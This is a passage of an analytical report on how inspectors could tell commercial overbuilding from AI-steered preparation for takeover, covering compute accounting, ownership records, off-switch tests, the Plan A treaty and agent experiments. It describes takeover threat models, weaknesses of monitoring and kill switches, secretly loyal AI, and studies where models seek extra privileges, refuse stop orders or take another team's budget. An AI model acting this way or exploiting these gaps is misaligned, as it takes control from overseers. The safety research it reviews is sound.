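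The telecom boom also had circular deals. Qwest and other carriers swapped network capacity and counted the swaps as sales, and Qwest later had to restate its accounts. The network equipment maker Cisco lent money to customers who were ordering more than they needed. When they couldn't repay, Cisco cut back its lending, and orders fell further. Foroohar reports that Cisco had $1.3 billion in financed lease debt in March 2001, while Nvidia's vendor financing is now just under $700 billion. The two numbers may not cover the same kinds of financing, but the gap is so large that ordinary human optimism could produce more unexplained demand in the AI buildout than it did in the telecom boom.

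### What overbuilding does to false alarms

Nobody has measured how often commercial booms overshoot demand, and the famous examples are a biased sample because they are remembered for ending badly. Transport planning offers a better sample. A 2005 study by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecasts with actual traffic for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail projects had fewer passengers than forecast, and the rail forecasts were on average about double the actual numbers.

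If honest builders of data centers were as optimistic as rail planners, a shortfall in demand would be very weak evidence of steering. Even if every steered project fell short, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which would raise a 1 percent estimate that a project is steered to about 1.1 percent. Rail planners may be more optimistic than companies that risk their own money, since planners often want the government to approve a project. But the telecom companies were also too optimistic, and they were risking their own and their lenders' money.

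A boom makes unexplained spending a weaker sign that a facility is steered. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 facilities are steered, and that 6 of those 10 have a large amount of spending that no known demand explains. Suppose also that 5 percent of commercial facilities have such spending in ordinary times and 40 percent do in a boom. The 6 steered facilities would then be among about 56 with unexplained spending in ordinary times, and among about 402 in a boom.

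| | Ordinary times | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Steered facilities flagged | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Commercial facilities flagged | about 50 of 990 | 396 of 990 |
| Flagged facilities that are steered | about 11% | about 1.5% |

To find the six, inspectors would visit about 56 facilities in ordinary times and about 400 in a boom, when nearly every owner they accused would be innocent. After a few hundred false alarms, people would probably stop listening to the inspectors.

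Comparing each facility with its competitors would help identify unexplained demand, because a boom raises everyone's forecasts together. If most data centers have 10 percent more capacity than they can sell and one has 60 percent more, the boom doesn't explain the difference. The comparison would work less well if many companies took advice from the same AI model, since its advice could push them all in the same direction and leave no unaffected companies to compare them with.

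### When output goes into more capacity

Two other signs might separate steered construction from ordinary overbuilding. One is output that goes mainly into building more capacity and rarely reaches human buyers. In *AI 2027*, for example, most new capacity in the special economic zones is used to build more capacity. Railway and telecom companies overestimated demand, but they still aimed to sell tickets and phone calls.

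Fast-growing economies also put much of their output into expansion. Investment was about 47 percent of China's GDP at its peak around 2011 and about 40 percent of South Korea's in the early 1990s, compared with about 20 percent in the United States now. Even at China's peak, more than half of output went to households, government services and exports. A large group of companies that put 90 percent of its output into expansion year after year would be well outside that range.

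Inspectors would have to measure unexplained demand across the whole group of companies, because single companies routinely sell nothing to consumers. A machine tool maker, for example, sells almost everything to other factories. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing the year before, with about $5 billion going to research and development and only about $2 billion to serving users. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason for this heavy reinvestment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use its AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Even when a company openly announces such a plan to investors, its computing records would look much like those of an AI trying to improve itself.

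An honest owner could also reinvest everything for years. At the ratio of output to equipment that Forethought used for American factories, a business that sold nothing could grow by about 48 percent a year if nothing wore out, making it about seven times as large after five years. Shareholders might accept the wait because they expect to sell much more later. The expansion would become suspicious if buyers offered good prices and the company kept growing instead of selling. Even then, an inspector would have to consider whether the managers just liked running a large company.

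Anthropic's accounts do not look suspicious by this measure, since between April and June its customers paid about twice what it spent on computing. The measure can't be applied to Tesla's robots yet, because Tesla is still their only customer.

### Paying to replace the last worker

The other sign is automation that loses money, especially when it replaces the last few people in a plant. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of a job and companies to hire people for the rest, because paying somebody to carry parts to a robot is cheaper than building a robot that can fetch them. If so, a company that wants profit will usually stop before the last person leaves, while an AI that wants to do without people has a reason to keep going.

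The losses could be very small compared with a company's sales. Suppose a night attendant costs a plant $60,000 a year, and a robot that could do all the same odd jobs would cost $200,000 a year. Replacing the attendant would lose the plant $140,000 a year, which is about 0.03 percent of sales if it sells $500 million of goods, and no shareholder would notice. An auditor who compared the cost of each job before and after automation could find the loss, especially if several plants had made the same change.

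Companies can also have innocent reasons for using robots at a loss. The job might be dangerous, or nobody might want to work nights. A company developing its own robots might use them to improve them, as Tesla may be doing with its internal training program. Managers can also automate too much. In 2018 Tesla installed too many robots while trying to speed up production of its Model 3 car. Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. Tesla removed some of the machinery and put people back.

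Tesla reversed course within months because the robots were slowing production and the people in charge wanted more cars. An AI steering the company would want it to keep the robots, and might keep finding reasons to do so, such as a forecast that the next version would be cheaper. For an inspector, a loss that continues after managers know about it is therefore stronger evidence of steering than the original purchase.

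The sign would also be weaker in some industries. In the debate with Lee, Cotra argued that AI companies will soon want many more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can produce. If there are too few skilled technicians to staff new chip plants, spending more on a robot than a technician earns could still be profitable, because the alternative is having no plant. Lee was not sure that automation would speed up such plants much, because he suspects the shortage is of know-how that workers have never written down. Automating a warehouse at a loss in a town with many job seekers would be harder to explain.

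Cotra wants a map of the AI supply chain, which would let auditors see which jobs had disappeared and compare the cost of each change. This would stop working once robots became cheaper than people at the last few tasks, as Cotra expects, because commercial builders and those preparing for an AI takeover would then both replace the last worker.

### What outsiders can see from a distance

Much of this evidence is in company records, but outsiders can see some of it without permission. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch's analysts can roughly estimate how much power a site can use from the number and size of the cooling units outside its buildings.

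Analysts can use a site's power capacity to estimate how many chips it can run. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, including power for the rest of the servers and the cooling. Analysts can compare the estimate with what a company says it has built, and use repeated images to track how fast construction is going. They might notice that a site has twice the cooling its owner's announcements could explain. But the estimate can be far off, because newer chips do more work with each unit of power and a building can be finished long before anybody installs chips in it. Images also don't show who is using the chips or for what.

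Electricity use shows how busy a site is, which capacity alone does not. Running at 140 megawatts all year would take about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours. If the utility's meter recorded 0.6 billion, the site would have averaged about half that power, either because chips sat idle or because part of the site was empty. Utilities have these readings but seldom publish them for single customers, so a regulator would have to request them. For sites that generate their own power, the regulator would need a second source, such as records of gas deliveries. A high reading would show only that the chips were working, since honest and misaligned AIs running these sites would both want to keep expensive chips busy.

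### Telling training from other work

Researchers who study AI arms control have looked for ways to tell what kind of work a data center is doing. They mostly want to distinguish training, in which thousands of chips build one new model, from inference, in which chips run a finished model for users. In a large training run, the chips work in step and then exchange large amounts of data, so the site's power use can rise and fall in a regular pattern. Inference usually runs on small groups of chips, and demand for it varies with the time of day.

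Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review methods that two rival states could use to check each other. They think it would probably be difficult to classify computing work from power readings alone if a state was trying to hide something. Temporary access to the code could make this feasible by giving inspectors correctly labeled examples to learn from.

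Scher and Thiergart found other methods more promising. One is to limit how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow to train a large model together with other groups. Inspectors would need to enter the building but would not have to read any code. In a more ambitious scheme, a tamper-resistant processor next to each chip would save samples of the chip's memory and check them against what the operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first, though inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

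Even perfectly sorting computing work into training and inference would not show whether construction was preparation for a takeover. A misaligned AI that advises a company on where to build plants steers construction entirely through inference, for a user who asked for the advice. An inspector who confirmed that a site did no secret training would rule out the building of an undeclared model there, but would learn nothing about the advice. The methods are also designed to catch a deceitful operator, and an operator whose construction is steered by an AI may be sincere.

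### Accounting for the computing time

Scher and Thiergart also discuss compute accounting, which compares the computing time a facility could supply with the uses recorded for it. It resembles the material balance that UN inspectors drew up for Iraq's growth medium. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check samples of it, and the operator then shows that the unaccounted-for time is too short for a forbidden project.

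Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips. Each could run for 8,760 hours a year, so they could supply 876 million chip-hours a year. An invented register might look like this.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 500 |
| Training new models | 200 |
| Research experiments | 80 |
| Testing, repairs and recorded idle time | 70 |
| **Total recorded** | **850** |
| **Possible supply** | **876** |
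| **Left over** | **26** |

About 3 percent of the supply is missing. That is as much as 2,970 chips could do by running all year.

The gap might come only from measurement error or poor records. If the operator measures each use to within 5 percent, the recorded total could be off by more than 40 million chip-hours, which is larger than the gap of 26 million. To be sure that those hours were missing, the operator would have to measure to within about 3 percent. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it reported 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpected, though it still achieved more than 90 percent useful training time. An operator that recorded repairs carelessly could easily lose track of 3 percent of its chip-hours.

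But a 3 percent gap at one large site could also be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, if the missing hours came from well-connected chips. If the chips are H100s working at 40 percent of their top speed, the missing 26 million chip-hours come to about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4.

Sampling could show whether the missing hours were real work. If they were, inspectors who checked a random chip at a random moment would have about a 3 percent chance of finding unrecorded work. After 99 independent checks, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once, because 0.97⁹⁹ is about 0.05. To recognize it, they would have to compare what the chip was doing with the register. One way is to rerun part of the declared work in another data center and compare the results. Scher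 and Thiergart call a facility that both sides would trust for this "a tall order". It would also have to be independent of any AI that managed the first site.

Accounts like these cover only the chips that the operator declares, so Scher and Thiergart put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow, and a chip that goes missing between the factory and its buyer is easier to notice than a hidden building.

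Missing chip-hours are also harder to investigate than a missing drum of growth medium. Someone might find the drum years later, or a record of its destruction. Unused computing time can't be recovered, and without chip or network logs, there is no evidence of how the rest was used.

### Honest records and hidden beneficiaries

Even if the register balances exactly and every label is true, an inspector still might not know whom the work served. The 200 million chip-hours for training did train a new model, but the register does not show whose goals that model has. The 500 million hours for customers may include thousands of answers about how many robots to order or where to put a power plant. Those answers served the customers, but if an AI favored the options with fewer people, they also served its purposes.

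Research has the same problem. Suppose 10 million of the research hours went into designing a better robot hand. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands as a sign of how close AI is to doing without people, but a company that sells robots also wants a better hand, to increase sales. The work is the same for either purpose, so an accountant could not split the hours between the company and the AI.

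A customer's name can also mislead. A cloud company knows which account paid for the computing, but the account might belong to a business whose software agents chose the work, paid the bill and used the results. The business would still be a customer, even if no person had asked for the computing.

The register would be more useful if it listed who requested each job, who approved it, and who received the results, and marked requests that came from an AI. Inspectors could then see whether people were requesting a smaller share of the work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research, and warns that its models' abilities may advance faster than its ability to make them safe, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Other companies are likely to use AI more in this way too, so the share requested by people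 would probably fall for commercial reasons as well. The register would also show a person who approves a hundred AI requests an hour as having agreed to each of them.

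## Ownership, operating control and the power to switch off

A computing register can list who requested each job, but not who really runs the site. Legal records seem more useful for that, since every data center and factory has an owner on paper. A factory owned by an AI, or one whose owner nobody could find, would be worth investigating.

### Can an AI own a factory?

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI can't own a factory in its own name. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the idea never became EU law.

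A company is a legal person, though, and software could control a company. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposed doing this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the steps. A founder creates an LLC as its only member and has it adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then transfers the machines and any rights in the software to the company and gives up membership. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and nobody inside it can overrule the software.

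The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would not let a company carry on after its last member left. Bayern thinks they would, but he also offers ways around the problem. The founder could create two companies, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Or a company could have thousands of members who can act only if they all agree, which Bayern (2019) thinks is hardly different from having none. One permissive state would be enough, because American courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to its internal affairs. Laws against AI personhood may not apply, since the legal person is the company and the software only makes its decisions.

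Courts do not seem to have ruled on such a company yet. It would be an awkward owner for a chip plant. If its software failed to answer a lawsuit, the company would lose by default, although Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer. Banks, insurers and planning offices would also want to deal with a person. An AI could gain the use of a factory much more easily by advising a company that already had one, and Bayern points out that software can direct some of an ordinary company's activities without controlling the rest.

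### Who has to name the owners

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if its papers name someone else. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and finds it alarming, because governments cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. A company would give an algorithm an identity, so the algorithm could trade and build up wealth without anyone learning what it was. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because software has no body for the police to seize.

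In 2021 Congress tried to end anonymous companies with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many small companies to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control. Listed companies and most large employers were exempt from the start, so the law would have revealed nothing new about a company like Tesla. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. It kept the duty only for foreign companies that register to do business there, and they no longer had to name their American owners. The change exempted more than 99 percent of the companies that the original rule covered.

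Britain, by contrast, has published a register of "people with significant control" since 2016, and in November 2025 it began requiring them to prove their identity. In the EU, the Court of Justice ended general public access to such registers in 2022 for privacy reasons, though journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still apply for access.

### Why the owner's name reveals little

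A perfect ownership register would be of little use for detecting steered construction, because the owners are real people who sincerely want a profit. If every steered plant and every ordinary plant has a genuine human owner, finding one is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The owner may also know little about what the company does. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern describes a colleague who was due a raise that a computer would apply in bulk. Possibly no human knew the new salary, but it was still legally binding. Similarly, if a company lets an AI place orders and it orders 1,500 robots, the company would owe payment even if no one had read the order.

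Even when people make all the decisions about a data center, the people who decide may not be the owners. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the company that owns Hyperion, Meta's huge data center in Louisiana, and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta still manages the construction and will rent the whole site. An inspector who relied on the title deeds would therefore start with the company that owns Hyperion instead of with Meta.

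Secrecy about ownership usually has a human explanation. Before Meta announced Hyperion, the local utility's filings identified the customer only as Laidley LLC, without naming Meta as its parent. Companies often buy land through subsidiaries like this so that sellers won't raise the price. Other owners conceal their identity to evade taxes or sanctions, or to hide assets in a divorce.

Some of the people who control AI may be hiding plans to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger. Anyone who seizes a state today needs help from many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would not face that check. A company's chief executive could also have an AI trained to be secretly loyal to one person and then sell it to the army. That loyalty could stay hidden through generations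 of AI systems if the AI helped to train its successors. A few people at a leading AI company could also keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

An AI secretly loyal to a human plotter would be hard to distinguish from a misaligned one, because both would behave well until the time came to act. But the plotter has to pay for things and benefit in the end, which leaves traces. Political scientists have counted more than 450 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, and there is no confirmed attempt by an AI. An inspector who finds a hidden owner should therefore suspect a human conspiracy well before a misaligned AI.

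### Four questions about who runs a plant

Operating control is a better guide than title. An inspector can find out who has it by trying things, without knowing what anyone intends.

| Question | What an inspector could try |
|---|---|
| Who can stop the plant? | Order a surprise stop, time it, and check that the signal doesn't pass through the AI's own software |
| Who can redirect it? | List every person and program that can change the machines' instructions, then ask for a change of product |
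| Can it run without the AI? | Switch the AI off for a week and measure output |
| Who checks its work? | Slip in some flawed plans or parts and count how many the checkers catch |

Someone other than a machine's owner may have the power to stop it. In 2022, Russian troops stole about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. By the time it reached Chechnya, someone had locked it remotely and the thieves couldn't start it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could also remotely disable the ones in Taiwan if China invaded.

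Stopping a plant is often easier than doing without it. When hackers locked the computers of the aluminum maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company kept many of its plants running by hand, with help from some retired workers who remembered the old methods. Jaguar Land Rover had no such fallback after a cyberattack in 2025. It stopped making cars for about five weeks, which by one estimate cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Neither attack involved an AI manager, but both show why an inspector should run the third test while the people who know the manual methods still work there.

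Checking is the easiest of the four to fake, since a person can sign off on something without examining it. In 2015, American investigators posing as passengers carried mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, though the screeners were at their posts and following procedure. A manager who approves an AI's construction plans all day might do no better. Planting errors in the plans would show whether the manager catches them.

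### Automated sites in 2025 and 2026

Google's data centers are an early example of AI control that people could limit and switch off. In 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose a set of actions. A separate local control system checked each instruction against safety limits before acting on it. Operators could end AI control at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary rules. Google also kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than would have saved the most energy, giving up some profit for more control. An inspector would worry about the opposite choice.

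By 2025, AI was helping to manage the chips' work as well as their cooling. In a test in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 Nvidia chips by 25 percent for three hours when the local grid was under strain. It slowed or paused jobs that users had marked as able to wait. Users therefore had some control, but a utility's signal could now change the work inside a data center without a technician making the decision. An inspector would want to know who else could send that signal.

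Google said the same year that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines across its data centers. The rule had been running for more than a year and recovered about 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. That makes the fourth question much easier to answer, since engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the rule.

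Factories publish less. Xiaomi says its phone plant in Beijing runs around the clock with the lights off, makes a phone about every six seconds, and uses software that finds and fixes production faults. It doesn't say whether people could keep the lines running without that software. At Hyundai, management and the company's South Korean union are in a dispute over who may change a plant. Hyundai plans to put humanoid robots into its new plant in Georgia from 2028, and in January 2026 the union declared that no robot would enter a workplace without its agreement. A workforce that can refuse new robots is one answer to the second question, though unions rarely think of themselves as a safeguard against AI takeover.

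AI companies are also automating their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an automated research intern that can handle a few days' work under human direction. However, Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

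All these figures are the companies' own, and no outsider has checked them. The companies might exaggerate to impress investors or understate to calm regulators. Anthropic also had its own models do the rating, so it scores poorly on the fourth question for this statistic. Neither figure shows how Anthropic would fare if it had to switch Claude off for a month, which would be better evidence about control than the share of code.

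A company could also limit what an AI may do without a person's approval. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, an opinion piece for network operators, Tsipursky suggests that an agent managing a network might read its data and recommend changes, but need approval to reroute traffic, spend money or reset passwords. The permissions would expire, and every deployment would have a fast way to stop it.

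### How fast a robot plant could turn to force

A loss of control is more dangerous if the plant could quickly make or become a weapon. Weapons production used to take years to set up. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in 1941 and didn't reach a bomber an hour until 1944. Small drones need much less work. Ukrainian soldiers turned ordinary camera drones into bombers by adding a release clip, and in 2024 Ukrainian workshops made well over a million drones, many from commercial parts.

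A software update might be enough to teach a general-purpose robot to guard a door or carry a rifle. At Musk's target rate for Optimus, Tesla would make about as many robots every month as there are police officers in the United States. Today's robots would make poor soldiers because they are clumsy, run down their batteries in hours and need people to repair them. An army of them would also need ammunition. But an inspector can't count on these limits to last.

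The owner or a government could order the change. Under the Defense Production Act, the American president can make companies put military contracts first, and China has a defense mobilization law. The robot's maker could make the change through an update, as could a hacker with the maker's passwords or an AI that managed the fleet. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged in 2022 not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, but the pledge does not bind their customers. Chinese troops displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog during exercises with Cambodia in 2024.

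An inspector could therefore ask how many people must approve an update and how fast it can spread. If a fleet of a million robots accepted updates for at most 5 percent of its robots a day, converting them all would take 20 days, and people would have time to notice the first 50,000 before the rest were changed. If one password could change the whole fleet overnight, it would make little difference that the robots had spent the previous year doing housework.

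Writing this into a treaty would be hard. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules on mobile AI devices to face severe political obstacles, especially when the devices are weapons. Data centers stay in one place, so most plans for international limits start with them.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Some limits would work whatever the builder intended. The most detailed set is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group presents the new work as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and each assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

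Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that begins with finding the chips. It explains that the chip supply chain is narrow enough for both governments to send auditors and allow sales only to licensed buyers. Investigators would trace existing chips through customer records and the heavy power use of large sites, and by the project's estimate could find 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centers, where each side could monitor the other's work.

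The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, though Astral Codex Ten thinks it could be ready in one to two years. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that most participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley agreed on a basic design. The operator declares what the chips are doing, and outsiders check the declaration using devices attached around the chips and a separate group of computers that can send out very little data. Simple totals would be easier to collect, but *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the total computing used in training, or the share of computing spent on it, reveals too little to rule out a secret project. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it possible, now or soon, to verify how much computing power a site has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training.

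Under the plan, each country could disable the other's new data centers. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centers in a country like Mongolia, and China in one like Canada, where the rival could seize them without bombing a capital city. He calls this mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, the plan is meant to return both sides to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it.

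Kokotajlo estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The plan also limits robots. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* that rapid AI-driven growth would take place in closely monitored zones, and that governments would auction permits for new computers and robots and share the proceeds with citizens.

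The zones are necessary because switching off data centers would not stop robots that run on their own chips. Both countries might also rely on AI advisers when deciding whether to use the switch. If those advisers shared a goal, as the rival systems in *AI 2027* come to do, having a second switch would add little safety.

### Cost, sabotage and officials who look away

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan could make a collapse more dangerous because it holds back software while the world keeps adding chips. The world would have about 100 times as many chips by 2033, and 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times faster. At that rate, a runaway that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less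 than a day in 2040.

That leaves little time to react. Suppose inspectors need three days to notice a violation, officials need four to agree on a response, and technicians need one to carry it out. In 2033, those eight days would leave about a week to spare. In 2040, the explosion would be over before the inspectors had noticed the violation.

Officials might also refuse to use the switch because of the damage that would follow. Countries avoid nuclear attacks because they expect retaliation, and Forethought points out that the same fear works against Plan A. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, so it might tolerate the violation instead. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip plants and robots to prevent a quick rebuild, and by then those might be most of the economy. This would do far more damage than Jaguar Land Rover's five weeks without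 making cars. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would avoid the delay, but it would give an AI control of the switch.

Somebody might also press the off switch for the wrong reason. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blogger's critique, describes a scenario in which China has come to depend less on AI chips than the United States and could gain by destroying everyone's. A hacker or an unstable leader might also destroy them. According to the critique, the plan would also let governments read most of what passes through the world's AI systems. The monitoring meant to catch a misaligned AI would greatly help anyone planning the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

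The same critique raises a problem of evidence that a better switch wouldn't solve. Nothing would show that a training run had become dangerous the way radar can show that missiles are in the air, so the alarm would come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Kokotajlo agrees that this is serious, and told Rodriguez that his greatest worry was regulators making a bad decision and approving something dangerous.

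People have ignored clear warnings before. Engineers repeatedly saw hot gas damage the seals on the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, but managers came to treat the damage as normal because each shuttle came back. The night before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers advised against launching because of the cold, and managers overruled them. People could come to accept an unexplained 3 percent of computing time, or a switch that took a little longer to work each year, in the same way.

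The plan's best answer is to make AI research public, so that a regulator hears from a company's rivals as well as the company. Replying to the critique, a project member argued that leaving the two governments to bargain over each case would still be much better than what they do now. Kokotajlo's group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he estimates about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

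Forethought leans toward pausing new chips first and letting software improve slowly. A government that regretted the pause could build more data centers later, while one that regretted building them would have to persuade the owners to destroy them. Kokotajlo replies that a chip can be destroyed but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Both would rather allow the kind of progress that can be undone, but they disagree about whether that is hardware or software.

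### Control and reversibility instead of purpose

Their argument suggests that an inspector could ask how long it would take people to stop a factory and undo its effects if it went wrong, and what that would cost, instead of asking what the factory is for. The answer matters in the same way whether the danger comes from a misaligned AI, a human conspiracy, or an AI that arrives ten years later, when the factory is already built.

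Whether people can still switch a plant off is a separate question from whether it was built for commerce or for takeover. A plant that an AI had steered would pass an off-switch test if people could still stop it, while an honest company's plant might fail because nobody remembered how to run it by hand. This mismatch is acceptable for most decisions, since regulators can require a tested off switch without accusing anyone, as they already require fire exits.

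Once someone finds a fault, it still matters whether it was deliberate. An electrician can fix a shutdown switch that was wired carelessly, but if the AI adviser weakened it on purpose, every other plant that took its advice needs checking too, and turning off one site would achieve little. An adviser that repeatedly advises several companies to postpone shutdown drills also deserves a closer look, although an AI patiently planning a takeover would recommend the drills.

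An inspector also cannot judge reversibility one plant at a time. Suppose a hundred automated power stations each pass a yearly test in which people switch off the AI for a week. The government could switch off all hundred stations at once and ask people to use less electricity if the stations supply 5 percent of the country's power, but not if they supply 60 percent, even though every station had passed. Regulators would have to test groups of plants together, starting with small groups, and record each year how much of the economy people could still run without AI.

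## Experiments and incidents that test an AI's motives

If a factory looks much the same whoever planned it, an inspector could examine the planner instead. Researchers can offer an AI model the same choice hundreds of times, change one detail, and read what it writes while it decides. Most of these tests use language models, the systems behind chatbots, as agents that run software themselves to carry out a task in many steps.

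### Taking more than a task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven leading models maintain a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 tasks in all. A model counted as seeking power if it gathered resources, avoided oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the task required. For example, a model that had to create an account for reading log files might also give itself full control of the machine.

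Another AI model judged the records and flagged 51 tasks. People reviewed those flags and agreed with 40, about 1.4 percent of all tasks. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.56 percent. The true rates could be higher, since people checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks and assumed the rest were innocent. In blatant cases, where the researchers told a model to expand its privileges and ignore attempts to stop it, the judge flagged every run.

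More than half of the 40 cases came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It often started later tasks in its queue before it had their instructions, guessing from the task names what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its apparent power-seeking to mistakes like this. Similarly, an AI planner that ordered robots for a second plant because it misread a schedule would appear to be seeking power.

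Models also sought power more often on harder tasks. They did so 8.7 percent of the time when they needed 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0 percent when they finished in five or fewer. Threatening to shut down models that failed too many tasks did not raise the rate. The judge flagged about 7 tasks when the researchers made only that threat and about 14 when they made none, though these numbers are too small to mean much. The results look more like models struggling with hard tasks than models with a standing plan to gain power.

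Some models also refused orders to stop. When the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60 to 70 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40 percent. Claude's stated reason was that someone was impersonating the operator. Developers want models to be wary of impostors, so the refusals are poor evidence of a motive, but an inspector testing operating control would still have to record that the stop order failed.

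Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried harder to find out why models break rules. They wrote seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can either cut services and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, which differed in conditions such as how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, and whether the official procedure worked. Ten models tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 attempts.

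The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure made the biggest difference, raising the number from 4 in 210 attempts to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In two versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task. They seem to have wanted the extra resources partly because they helped with the task.

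But the models wanted these resources for the job they had been given. In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed from the records, the model had tried the official procedure first. When the budget fell 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. Instrumental convergence applies to goals an owner assigns as much as to any others, so an AI that acquires too much may just be overeager to complete its assigned task.

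Harsher tests can elicit more misbehavior but make it harder to interpret. *PropensityBench* (2025) puts models under pressure on scales from level 1 to level 9. On one scale, the agent's influence over its organization rises from under 5 percent to 99.9 percent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that models in that benchmark often chose dangerous tools under pressure. They also describe studies in which models frequently sabotaged their own shutdown during simple math tasks. A later analysis traced much of that behavior to ambiguous instructions, since the models had to finish a task and also allow a shutdown.

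### AI systems that run small businesses

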